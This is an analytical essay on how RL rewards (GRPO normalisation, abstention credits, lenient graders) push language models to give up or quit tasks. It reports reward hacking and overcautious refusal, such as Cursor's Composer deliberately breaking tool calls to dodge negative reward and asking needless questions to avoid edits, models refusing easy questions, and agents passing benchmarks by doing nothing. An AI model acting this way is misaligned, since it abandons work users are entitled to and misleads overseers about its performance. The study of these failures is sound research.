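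The paper found the same division by response length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it. It suggests that the habit may have come from pretraining, where every text has the same fixed length and the division is harmless. The paper's own method, Dr. GRPO, instead divides by a constant such as the token limit, and also drops the division by the standard deviation.

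In experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers grew longer as the reward rose under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, but did not grow without limit under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers substantially shorter on the test problems. Since Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

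Fatemi and colleagues object that this account covers only the denominator. A longer answer also adds terms to the sum, so its average loss isn't necessarily smaller. They suggest instead that a negative advantage encourages longer answers because lowering the probability of the attempt's final token reduces the loss. When the advantage is positive, raising that probability reduces the loss.

Their point about the sum is correct, but it concerns the loss of a whole answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes the push on each token, which does shrink as the answer gets longer. Their alternative also leaves out the tokens other than EOS in a failed attempt. Lowering the probability of a token that continued the answer makes EOS slightly more likely at that position. If all the endings have the same advantage and every token has the same weight, the pushes for and against EOS cancel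 on average.

Dividing by length upsets this balance. Suppose a model has written 99 tokens and can either stop with the next one or continue to 1,000, and that the answer fails either way, with an advantage of −0.5. The push against stopping is 0.5/100 = 0.005, and the push against continuing is 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005, so the update makes stopping less likely on average. Without the division, Fatemi and colleagues' observation about the last token does not amount to a general pressure towards longer answers.

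### Conflicting evidence on length

Other experiments partly support the account of length bias. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two supervised versions of the training. The model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than the model trained only on correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and found that its wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. That gap alone is weak evidence of length bias, because hard problems tend to need longer answers and models get them wrong more often. Fatemi and colleagues tested Phi-4 without further training, and its answers on MATH-500 averaged 529 tokens when correct and 1,107 when wrong.

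But removing the division sometimes makes answers longer. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that *DAPO*'s loss, which gives every token in the group equal weight, consistently produced longer answers than GRPO's. Tang and colleagues also saw answers grow with a token-level loss, but not with a loss averaged over each answer. Dr. GRPO also gives every token equal weight, yet its answers were shorter than GRPO's.

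*Balanced Aggregation* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. When every token has equal weight, a long attempt has more total influence than a short one, and whether it encourages or discourages long text depends on whether it succeeded. In a group with one success and three failures, if each failure is ten times as long as the success, the negative updates outweigh the positive ones ten to one, and most of the update discourages long, failed text. If the success is instead ten times as long as each failure, the positive updates outweigh the negative ones and reinforce long text. GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, which keeps the positive and negative totals equal.

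Removing the division could therefore shorten answers in a run where failures are long and lengthen them in a run where successes are long. The studies also differ in model, data and other settings, so this may not be the whole explanation. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias in GRPO as fairly minor, because positive and negative updates roughly balance. It predicts that high accuracy will favour shorter answers and low accuracy longer ones, and reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole answers.

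Dividing by response length can also favour stopping before a task is complete. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a vision model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages. If a list of 20 objects and a list of 80 have the same positive advantage, and each object takes the same number of tokens, each token in the shorter list gets four times the weight in the update. The paper concludes from the formula that standard GRPO steers the model towards listing fewer objects, and it divides by a constant instead, as Dr. GRPO does. Some of the pressure must also come from the reward, because it already gave shorter lists positive advantages more often.

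### Dividing by the number of turns

Some versions of GRPO for multi-turn tasks also divide by the number of turns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, using ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns at a maths problem. One plans and monitors the work, and the other carries out the steps. Both use the same model with different instructions, and they share a reward for the final answer.

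After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written. The researchers call such an agent lazy. To measure each agent's influence, they blocked the model's attention to one turn and calculated how much the predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had a substantial influence. During training, the second agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew.

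The researchers trace this to the division by turns. If two attempts start in the same way and earn the same reward, but one takes two turns and the other six, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the shorter attempt and 1/6 in the longer one. The shorter attempt has the stronger effect on the shared turn unless the longer attempt's gradient there is at least three times as large before weighting. They also found that attempts with lazy behaviour took fewer turns early in training. The pressure towards fewer turns comes from the update rule, since the reward doesn't favour them.

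Their own inequality implies that the update penalises shorter failed attempts more, although they say it penalises them less and that the bias therefore holds for failures too. When the advantage is negative, a larger gradient is a stronger penalty, so each turn of a failed two-turn attempt is discouraged about three times as strongly as each turn of a failed six-turn attempt. The bias therefore favours short successes and long failures, as division by tokens does. It can encourage laziness only where an attempt with idle turns still succeeds, which is plausible when the planner can solve the problem alone.

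Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't eliminate it. The final method also rewards turns according to their influence and lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. On a 7-billion-parameter model, restoring only the division by turns lowered accuracy on every test that the researchers reported for this comparison:

| Test | Full method | With division by turns |
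|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.3% | 47.9% |

The first two differences are two problems out of 30 and three out of 40. The comparison measures accuracy rather than idle turns, so it is more direct evidence for removing the division than for the explanation of laziness. With the division still in place, a prompt that discouraged trivial replies narrowed the gap in influence between the agents and raised ReMA's accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.4% to 75.6%.

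## Credit for refusing or saying "I don't know"

Most of the incentives to quit described so far were side effects of some other aim. Developers also deliberately reward giving up, by scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer. When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, refusing never scores better than guessing, but even a small credit for refusing can change that. The size of the credit determines which problems a model should refuse, though whether it learns to refuse exactly those depends on the training.

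### The threshold for abstaining

The usual scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. In the break-even rule this means R = 1, w = λ and e = c = 0, so

p* = (0 + λ + 0) / (1 + λ) = λ/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, abstaining earns a higher expected reward than answering when the chance of being right is below 50%. With λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with λ = 9 it is 90%. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and λ = 3, the expected reward for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it does better to abstain. In general, a model with success rate p should abstain when λ exceeds p/(1 − p).

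Some researchers instead give 0 for a wrong answer and a credit e, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. The threshold is then e. The two schemes are equivalent when e = λ/(1 + λ), because adding λ to the scores 1, 0 and −λ and then dividing by 1 + λ gives 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of risking an error. The rule applies to each problem separately. With λ = 3, a model should answer a question it gets right 95% of the time and refuse one it gets right 20% of the time, regardless of its average accuracy.

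### Why developers reward refusals

One reason to reward abstention is to reduce confident errors. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that frontier models almost never abstained on maths, medical and science questions, even when the prompt described severe penalties for mistakes. They concluded that a prompt can't undo training that rewards any answer over none, and proposed training with the three-way reward instead. When a model abstains, the question can then go to another model that takes more risk.

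In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to adjust its caution to the prompt. On AIME problems, its most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model would have got most of the questions it stopped answering wrong.

Refusals can also save computation. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied the arithmetic puzzle Countdown in *Knowing When to Quit*, which shares its title with Davidov and colleagues' paper. When a model attempted puzzles that it usually failed, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as when it refused. After they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse such puzzles, its answers were 16% shorter on AIME 2024 and 25% shorter on GPQA, while its accuracy fell by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively.

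### Penalties on either side of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether the threshold predicts what a model learns. They gave school maths problems from GSM8K to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could end with a number or with "I don't know". Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the critical penalty under the rule is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained it with GRPO for 100 steps at each of four penalties, without dividing by the standard deviation.

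| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Share of new problems refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the critical value) | 37% | 1% and 3% (two seeds) |
| 1.88 (0.8 times) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times) | 90% | At least 99% (two seeds) |

The model had refused 2% of the problems before training, so the two lower penalties changed almost nothing. At the highest penalty, it refused every problem, including those it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

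Those refusals were not optimal, because on a problem that the model always solves, answering earns 1 and refusing earns 0 under any penalty. But answering everything would have earned an average of 0.70 − 0.30 × 9.38, or about −2.1. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, a strong push to refuse the doubtful ones also made it refuse the certain ones. Under the low penalties, it still answered most of the problems that it should have refused. In both cases, the model's average accuracy affected its behavior more than its chance of solving each problem did.

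The run with a penalty of 2.93 kept answering, although the rule predicted otherwise. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the problems it answered rose past the 75% needed to make answering worthwhile, before the model had stopped answering. Refusing the hardest problems would also raise this accuracy, but it rose to 79% even at the lowest penalty, where the model refused almost nothing. Most of the gain therefore came from the model getting better at the problems. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, well short of the required 90%, and the model eventually stopped answering in both.

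Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between improving and giving up. The abstention run that won it used only one seed, but they have better evidence from a logic task in which the model can either take a sure reward or attempt an answer that a program checks. An attempt was initially worth 95% of the sure reward. All four runs with real checking fell at first and then recovered. In four other runs, attempts earned the reward at random, at the model's original success rate, so improving brought no benefit, and all four runs collapsed.

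This suggests starting with a mild penalty and raising it as the model improves. The rule allows a penalty of about 3.8 once the model reaches 79% accuracy, compared with 2.3 at the start. On the harder version of the logic task, a model that first trained under a generous reward kept attempting at least 67% of the time after the reward became harsher. When the same model trained under the harsh reward from the start, its attempt rate fell to between 4% and 15%. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't test this schedule on abstention.

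### Hard questions that silence easy ones

Che and colleagues isolated the spillover from hard problems to easy ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short factual questions, some that it usually got right and others that it usually got wrong, mixed so that answering every question would lose reward on average. The model had to start with one of two tokens, one of which marked a refusal and ended the attempt.

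Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering 500 new questions of the easier type fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three seeds. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a comparison run, the hard questions stayed in the training data but their rewards no longer affected the update, and the median stayed at 1.000. The model had therefore learned to refuse easy questions because of the penalties on hard ones.

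A developer could easily miss this because the average reward goes up. If a model answers every question and its average reward is negative, refusing more often raises that average, which approaches zero as the model stops answering.

The KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Let a be the probability of answering, m the expected score for answering, and v the log-odds of answering, with v₀ their value in the reference model. If the model could adjust each question separately, the push on v would be

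a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the KL penalty. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.00002 when it answers once in 50,000 attempts, so at that point both terms put very little pressure on the model to resume answering. Refusing everything also adds little to the KL penalty. If the reference model refuses 12% of the time, always refusing gives a divergence of log(1/0.12), or about 2.1 nats. At β = 0.01, this lowers the reward by 0.02.

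A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, gave no answers for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the questions it could answer. This happened in a single run, and few developers would wait that long.

These results don't mean that the three-way reward always fails. Che and colleagues built their mixture to make answering every question unprofitable, and they cite two earlier projects, TruthRL and TIAR, that reduced false answers with λ = 1 without runaway refusal. They also tested only a single-token refusal, not refusals written in ordinary words.

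Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different error. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts are refusals and one is an answer. The answer's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, for any λ, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. With λ = 4.5, a model with a 70% chance of being right should refuse, since answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4.5 = −0.65. But the lone answer's average advantage is 0.7 × 3.87 − 0.3 × 3.87, or about +1.5, so the update makes answering more likely. When nearly all attempts are refusals, GRPO behaves as if λ were 1 and the threshold were 50%. For questions where the chance of being right is between 50% and the intended threshold, Che and colleagues calculate that the model settles at about one answer per group, so the group size determines how often it refuses.

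### Models that rarely try refusing

Guan and colleagues had the opposite difficulty. They scored a correct Countdown answer 1 and a wrong one −1, and varied the score for a refusal. Scoring a refusal −1, like a wrong answer, gives the ordinary neutral reward. With a score of 0, answering earns more than refusing on average only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being correct. A score of 0.5 raises that threshold to 75%. Their method, CaRL (capability-aligned reinforcement learning), scores a refusal 0 and adds artificial refusals to the training data.

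| Training | 8B refusals | 8B accuracy | 14B refusals | 14B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 59.7% | 7.9% | 63.3% |
| Refusal scores −1 | 0.3% | 64.1% | 2.2% | 56.4% |
| Refusal scores 0 | 0.5% | 62.7% | 24.6% | 68.2% |
| Refusal scores 0.5 | 0.6% | 63.4% | Not reported | Not reported |
| CaRL | 37.2% | 61.0% | 32.5% | 67.3% |

Ordinary training nearly eliminated refusals in the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarding them barely helped. The reward was large enough to make refusing worthwhile. With 0.5 for a refusal, the trained model's answers earned an average reward of about 0.28, so refusing every puzzle would have scored higher. The CaRL model's answers would have averaged about 0.78 under the same reward, so the 8B model missed a large gain from refusing the right puzzles.

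The researchers' explanation is that models trained to be helpful almost never refuse, so training has no refusals to reinforce. They report a 0% refusal rate for untrained models, but their main results show 13.9% for this model. If that rate held on every puzzle, about 91% of their groups of 16 attempts would contain a refusal. The 14B model refused less often at the start and still learned from the reward alone. Rarity could still be the cause if the refusals were concentrated on a few puzzles or came from a different prompt, but the published figures don't establish that it was.

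CaRL's remedy is to create refusals from failed attempts. It keeps each failed attempt's reasoning up to the final answer, replaces the answer with an apology and a short summary of what the model tried, and adds the result to the group with a reward of 0. In a group with s successes and f failures, the average reward becomes (s − f)/(s + 2f). A refusal's reward of 0 is above average only when s is smaller than f, so the method encourages refusing only on puzzles that the model fails more than half the time, which is the threshold the reward implies.

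It also means that the model learns mainly to refuse a puzzle it solved once in 16 attempts, although it might have learned to solve that puzzle with more practice. The 8B model solved 61.0% of the puzzles after CaRL and 64.1% after ordinary training, so the extra refusals may have replaced some correct answers. On Sudoku, which wasn't in the training data, its refusals rose from 10.6% to 36.6% while its accuracy stayed about the same. The 14B model's Sudoku accuracy fell from 50.8% to 44.9%, but ordinary training lowered it slightly more.

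Imitating refusals without reinforcement learning worked much worse. The researchers fine-tuned the 8B model on a fixed set of correct solutions and valid refusals. The fine-tuned model did reasonably well on Countdown but refused 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none. The original model had solved 47% of them.

### Search agents that stop searching

Agents that search for evidence can refuse too early or too rarely. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require several Wikipedia searches. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and a reply of "not enough information" earned a fixed credit.

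With no credit for refusing, the agent answered 49.3% of the questions correctly. With a credit of only 0.05, it refused 99.9% of them and got none right. Answering would have earned more reward than refusing at any accuracy above 5%, and the agent could have done far better than that, so refusing everything was a very poor policy under this reward.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributed, since it magnifies even a small reward when no attempt in the group succeeds. If 15 of 16 attempts at a question fail and the other is a refusal, the refusal gets as large an advantage as a lone correct answer would. An agent that is still learning to search produces many such groups.

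Zhang and colleagues attribute such "lazy refusal" to searching being harder than refusing. Their reward has no penalty for searches, though, so difficulty matters only because it makes success less likely. Here too, agents that were already competent had less to gain from refusing. Those that had first imitated 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model didn't collapse. With a credit of 0.2 for refusing, they refused 23.9% of the questions and answered 48.8% correctly. When refusing earned nothing, they answered 55.2% correctly.

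The researchers' method sets a separate credit for each question. It first estimates the agent's chance p of answering correctly, from a version trained without any credit for refusing, and then sets the credit to

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. For a question with p = 0.3, the credit is 0.70 at γ = 1 but only 0.21 at γ = 0.2. Refusing then pays when p is below 1 − p^γ, so lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 moves the break-even rate from 50% to about 25%. The method also reduces the credit whenever the agent refuses more often than expected across a batch, and raises it when the agent refuses less often. In the extreme, a refusal can score as low as −1.

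At γ = 0.2, even the agent trained from scratch avoided the collapse, answering 45.9% of questions correctly and refusing 24.6%. For the agent that started from imitation, wrong answers fell from 43.6% to 27.9% and correct ones from 55.2% to 52.9%. However, the credit depends on the agent's skill before this stage of training, so the original estimate can keep rewarding refusals on a question after the agent improves on it.

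### Giving more weight to rare successes

Arora and colleagues showed that a model can learn to always give up even when every task is solvable. They trained a small neural network, not a language model, to move through mazes whose goal was always reachable. Reaching the goal scored 1, returning to a nearby safe square earned a smaller credit, and hitting a wall or running out of time scored 0. With a credit of 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO soon produced a network that always went to the safe square. With RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, the same thing happened at every credit of 0.3 or more, while at 0.1 the network almost never used the safe square.

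Training with RLOO also led a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to abstain on every maths training problem when abstaining earned a credit of 0.4. The explanation is similar to the one Che and colleagues give: a model that almost always abstains gets almost no training signal to try again.

Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with

(1 − e) log(chance of success) + e log(1 − chance of error),

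where e is the credit for giving up. Consider a group of 16 attempts with one success, five refusals and ten errors, at e = 0.4. With ordinary rewards and no division by the standard deviation, the success has an advantage of +0.81, and the five refusals together have +1.06. Under GracefulRL, the success has about +0.60 and the refusals together only +0.02. The update still discourages errors, but it mostly reinforces the success. The method does need a success to work with, since a group of 16 refusals produces no update under either approach.

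With GracefulRL, the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 21% of its training problems and abstained on 58%. In Minesweeper, giving up meant avoiding mines without clearing the board. When this earned a credit of 0.5, a 4-billion-parameter model won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. When it earned nothing, the model won 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. Credit for caution can therefore also raise the success rate, perhaps because cautious play leads to positions that are easier to win. But RLOO with the same credit produced a model that never won and never hit a mine.

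The new objective also changes when refusing is best, giving up some calibration so that the model keeps trying. If a model's answers to a problem are right with probability q, GracefulRL favours answering every time when q is at least e. When q is below e, it favours answering in a fraction (1 − e)/(1 − q) of attempts, while the ordinary reward would favour never answering. At e = 0.8 and q = 0.1, for example, the model should still answer 22% of the time. The AIME results fit this. At e = 0.8, at most two thirds of the cautious model's answers were correct, and refusing every problem would have earned slightly more under the stated reward.

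### Deciding to stop outside the training reward

A developer can also leave the model's training unchanged and use a separate system to decide when the model should stop. Davidov and colleagues' abstention token works this way in their experiments. A small network estimates the chance of success at every token, and the system halts the answer when the estimate falls below the reward for abstaining. The model never receives that reward in training, so it has no incentive to give up, and the developer can change the threshold at any time.

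Davidov and colleagues tested this on OlympiadBench, a set of competition maths problems. Phi-3-mini solved 16% of the problems overall. When the system halted 90% of its answers, 64% of the answers it finished were correct. The best method that decided whether to halt before the answer began, or at a fixed point within it, reached 34%. For a stronger model, the figures were 91% and 75%. On average, the halts came in the first half of the answer.

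The paper proves that, if the estimates are exact, the rule never lowers the expected reward compared with letting every answer finish. The rule can still stop too soon because, like the simple break-even rule, it doesn't account for the option to quit later. The paper also proves that the rule is optimal for a model that already answers as well as possible. With a correct-or-wrong reward, such a model's chance of success is always either 0 or 1, so waiting would provide no new information, although it often does for real models.

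Che and colleagues propose a similar separation. During training, their model must answer every question and state its confidence. A threshold turns low-confidence answers into refusals only after training. The model earns 1 minus the squared gap between its confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With this score alone, a model could earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. A model with a 30% chance of being right that reports 30% earns 0.79 on average, while one that makes sure it is wrong and reports 0% earns 1. Adding 2 points for a correct answer raises the first average to 1.39 and leaves the second at 1, so the model earns more by trying to answer correctly.

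On the same mixture of questions that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, this training raised its accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of questions it answered from 47% to about 80%. A separate linear layer produced the confidence levels, so the result doesn't show that a model would state its confidence accurately in words. Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL did better than an earlier method of this kind, which gave only 1 point for a correct answer. According to Che and colleagues' analysis, a reward that small leaves almost no incentive to improve on questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

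### When abstaining is calibrated and when it is quitting

By the definition used here, a model quits whenever it refuses a problem it had some chance of solving, but rewarding the refusal can still be right. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, a model with a 60% chance of being correct should refuse, and training with λ = 9 teaches it to. If errors do little harm and the developer chose λ = 9 only to make the model sound careful, the same reward teaches it to abandon useful work. The model's behaviour can't show which case applies, because the cases differ in how much harm an error would do.

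Researchers can more easily measure whether a model refuses more than its reward justifies, by forcing it to answer the questions it refused and comparing its accuracy with the threshold. By this test, Che and colleagues' model lost reward by refusing easy questions, since its forced answers were right at least 94% of the time. The network in Arora and colleagues' mazes gave up on tasks that it could have learned to complete. But a model loses nothing by refusing questions that have no answer. Arora and colleagues' maths-trained model was better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones when the credit for refusing was 0.8 than when it was 0.2, even in subjects such as history and medicine.

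Forcing a model to answer at once can underestimate the chance that it would have answered correctly had it not refused. A model that refuses in its first sentence might have a 20% chance of being right with an immediate guess and a 70% chance after 5,000 tokens of work. If it should refuse only when its chance is below 50%, the refusal looks justified at 20% but premature at 70%. A fair test would let the model work for as long as it normally does before answering. It would also have to detect other forms of refusal, such as a clarifying question that an agent asks mainly to avoid a risky edit.

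The threshold also moves as a model learns. Refusing a problem with a 20% success rate is correct at λ = 1, but a model that always refuses it gets no more practice and stays at 20%. The refusal would look well calibrated in an evaluation at the end of training, even if a model that had kept trying would solve the problem most of the time.

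## Unintended payments for quitting

A developer who gives credit for "I don't know" at least chooses how much credit to give. Developers can also reward quitting by accident, when a scoring program treats one way of ending an attempt more leniently than an ordinary failure. In the break-even rule,

p* = (e + w + cL) / (R + w),

this raises e, the reward for quitting, above −w, the reward for failing. The model may then do better to quit even if further work carries no penalty.

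### Broken tool calls at Cursor

Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two cases of unintended rewards for quitting. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on live use. It turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests the new version, and can release one as often as every five hours.

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example in which a tool call was invalid. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to deliberately make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

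Cursor has not published the reward values, but if, for example, success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt counts as 0, the break-even success rate is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 50%. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model gains 0.6 on average by breaking the call instead. Even a reward of 0 therefore favors quitting whenever an honest attempt has a negative expected reward.

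Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they also score −1, p* falls to zero, and breaking the call on the same task scores 0.4 less on average than making a valid one.

Treating a discarded attempt as a reward of 0 is a simplification. A discarded attempt has no effect on the model, as if its advantage (its reward minus the baseline) were zero, so discarding it in effect gives it the baseline reward. Even a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure can then favour quitting. If the baseline is an average success rate of 60% across all tasks, honest attempts at a task with a 20% chance of success have an average advantage of −0.4. Training makes those attempts less likely but does not penalise broken calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of attempts at that task.

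A separate baseline for each task would weaken this effect. Honest attempts would then have an average advantage of zero, and breaking a call would help only once an attempt was going worse than usual. GRPO gets such a baseline by making several attempts at one prompt, but a live request normally receives only one response, so Cursor probably has to compare different requests or train a critic. Comparing across requests would especially favour broken calls on difficult tasks, where Jackson and colleagues saw them.

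By the same reasoning, masking truncated answers protects them from a negative score. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents, likewise leaves out attempts that end in a timeout or a failed setup, so that the results reflect the agent's behaviour and not infrastructure faults. An agent can't exploit a setup that fails before the agent acts, but it could cause a timeout by running a command that never finishes, so timeouts are riskier to discard.

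### Questions instead of edits

Composer's second way of stopping was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It learned to do this because part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues write that editing rates fall "precipitously" if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

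A model that asks a question may still go on to finish the task. Suppose a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. If a request is ambiguous, an immediate edit might have a 40% chance of being good, for an expected reward of −0.2. If the user's answer would raise that chance to 80%, asking before editing has an expected reward of 0.6. Cursor wants the model to ask in such cases.

With these scores, though, an immediate edit is better than a question with no follow-up whenever the edit has more than a 50% chance of being right. Editing rates should therefore level off once the model has stopped making its riskiest edits. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in their reward function meant the incentive "never reverses", but they don't explain the quirk. Spillover could also have contributed, as it did when penalties on hard questions led Che and colleagues' model to stop answering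 easy ones.

Both cases rest on Cursor's own description, which includes few figures. The company doesn't report how often Composer broke calls, how far editing fell or what happened in a comparison run. It also describes the broken calls as deliberate, although difficult tasks may produce more accidental errors. Stronger evidence would be a rise in broken calls during training, concentrated on the tasks Composer was likely to fail.

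Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get away with cheating in live training because real users notice when their work isn't done. But users' complaints about broken calls couldn't correct the model while Cursor was discarding those examples. Live training improved Composer 1.5 overall. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, though these figures don't isolate the effect of either fix.

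### When Cursor rewards silence on purpose

Cursor uses the same arithmetic intentionally in Tab, a model that suggests the user's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. The break-even acceptance rate is 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25) = 25%, which is the threshold they wanted. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

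The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate than before. Assuming the model had the same number of opportunities, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the suggestions it stopped making were ones users would have rejected.

Offering no edit also does less harm in Tab than in Composer, because Tab runs again at the next keystroke. A user who asks Composer for an edit and gets a broken call or an unnecessary question has to ask again.

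### Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The agent talks to a user played by a language model and can look up and change records in a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and, on some tasks, checks whether the agent gave the user certain information.

Some requests are impossible under the company's rules, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. But an agent that stops immediately also leaves it unchanged. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such an agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o. An agent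 that sent the user all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

A later audit, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), found that an empty attempt satisfied 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%. The earlier figure of 6% corresponds to about seven tasks.

If this check served as a training reward, its effect would depend on whether the agent could recognise the tasks it could pass by doing nothing. An agent that couldn't would get an average reward of 0.38 on the airline tasks by doing nothing, so p* would be 38%. A model that passed 35% of those tasks would score higher by ignoring every customer. On the retail tasks, p* would be only 4% to 6%. An agent that could recognise the impossible requests would gain nothing by ignoring the others. On the impossible ones, it would get a reward of 1 whether it ignored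 the customer or refused properly, so the reward would give it no reason to check the booking or explain the decision.

This benchmark flaw affects a model's behaviour only if developers train on the same check, as several groups have done. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MUA-RL*, trained models of three sizes on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If the idle agent's 38% corresponds to 19 of the airline tasks, and the later count of five holds for retail, at least 24 of the 165 tasks (about 15%) rewarded doing nothing.

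The true share may have been higher, because Zhao and colleagues dropped the check on what the agent told the user after finding that it made it harder to learn to use tools correctly. Without the check, an agent could also pass by doing nothing when the user wanted only information, such as how many items of clothing were in stock. The researchers argue that their simple reward limits reward hacking because only a fully resolved task earns anything, but this doesn't hold for tasks where an unchanged database counts as a resolution.

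The trained models evidently didn't stop working altogether. The largest scored 67.3% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, an updated version of the benchmark, and an idle agent would be unlikely to reach that score if most of those tasks require a change to the database. The average could still hide a smaller shift towards inaction. Separate results for tasks that require a change and tasks that don't could reveal it.

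Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, also trained on the original airline tasks. About 56% of attempts passed during training. An agent that did nothing would have passed 38%, so complete inaction would have lowered the average reward. The larger of their two models improved from 58.0% to 69.5% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench.

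Their final reward did contain a small incentive to leave the database alone. The agent lost 0.1 for making a change that wasn't among the expected actions, and scored 0 for looking something up. On a task that needs one change, it earned 1 for the correct change and another 1 for completing the task. Ignoring discounting and the later scaling of rewards, p* for attempting the change is 0.1/2.1, or about 5%, so the incentive matters only when the agent is almost certain to get the change wrong.

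Researchers still train on checks of this kind. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses 80 retail tasks from τ²-bench and rewards the agent with the benchmark's pass-or-fail database check. The same flaw can arise outside customer service. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, Zhu and colleagues found that the language-model judge accepted an empty reply when the expected answer was "N/A".

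### Paying for the form of an answer

A grader can also give too much reward to a model that gives up if it scores the form of the answer. Zhang and colleagues found an extreme example in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service and submits a cleaned set. Under the original grader, an empty file with tidy metadata and a good log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct ones. Used as a training reward, this grader would have rewarded fabrication at least as much as any honest attempt. The researchers now also score submissions against the true records.

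*Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave up its reasoning during training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school maths problems from GSM8K, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 200 tokens. The model received separate rewards for answering correctly, giving an integer, and putting its reasoning and answer in the required tags.

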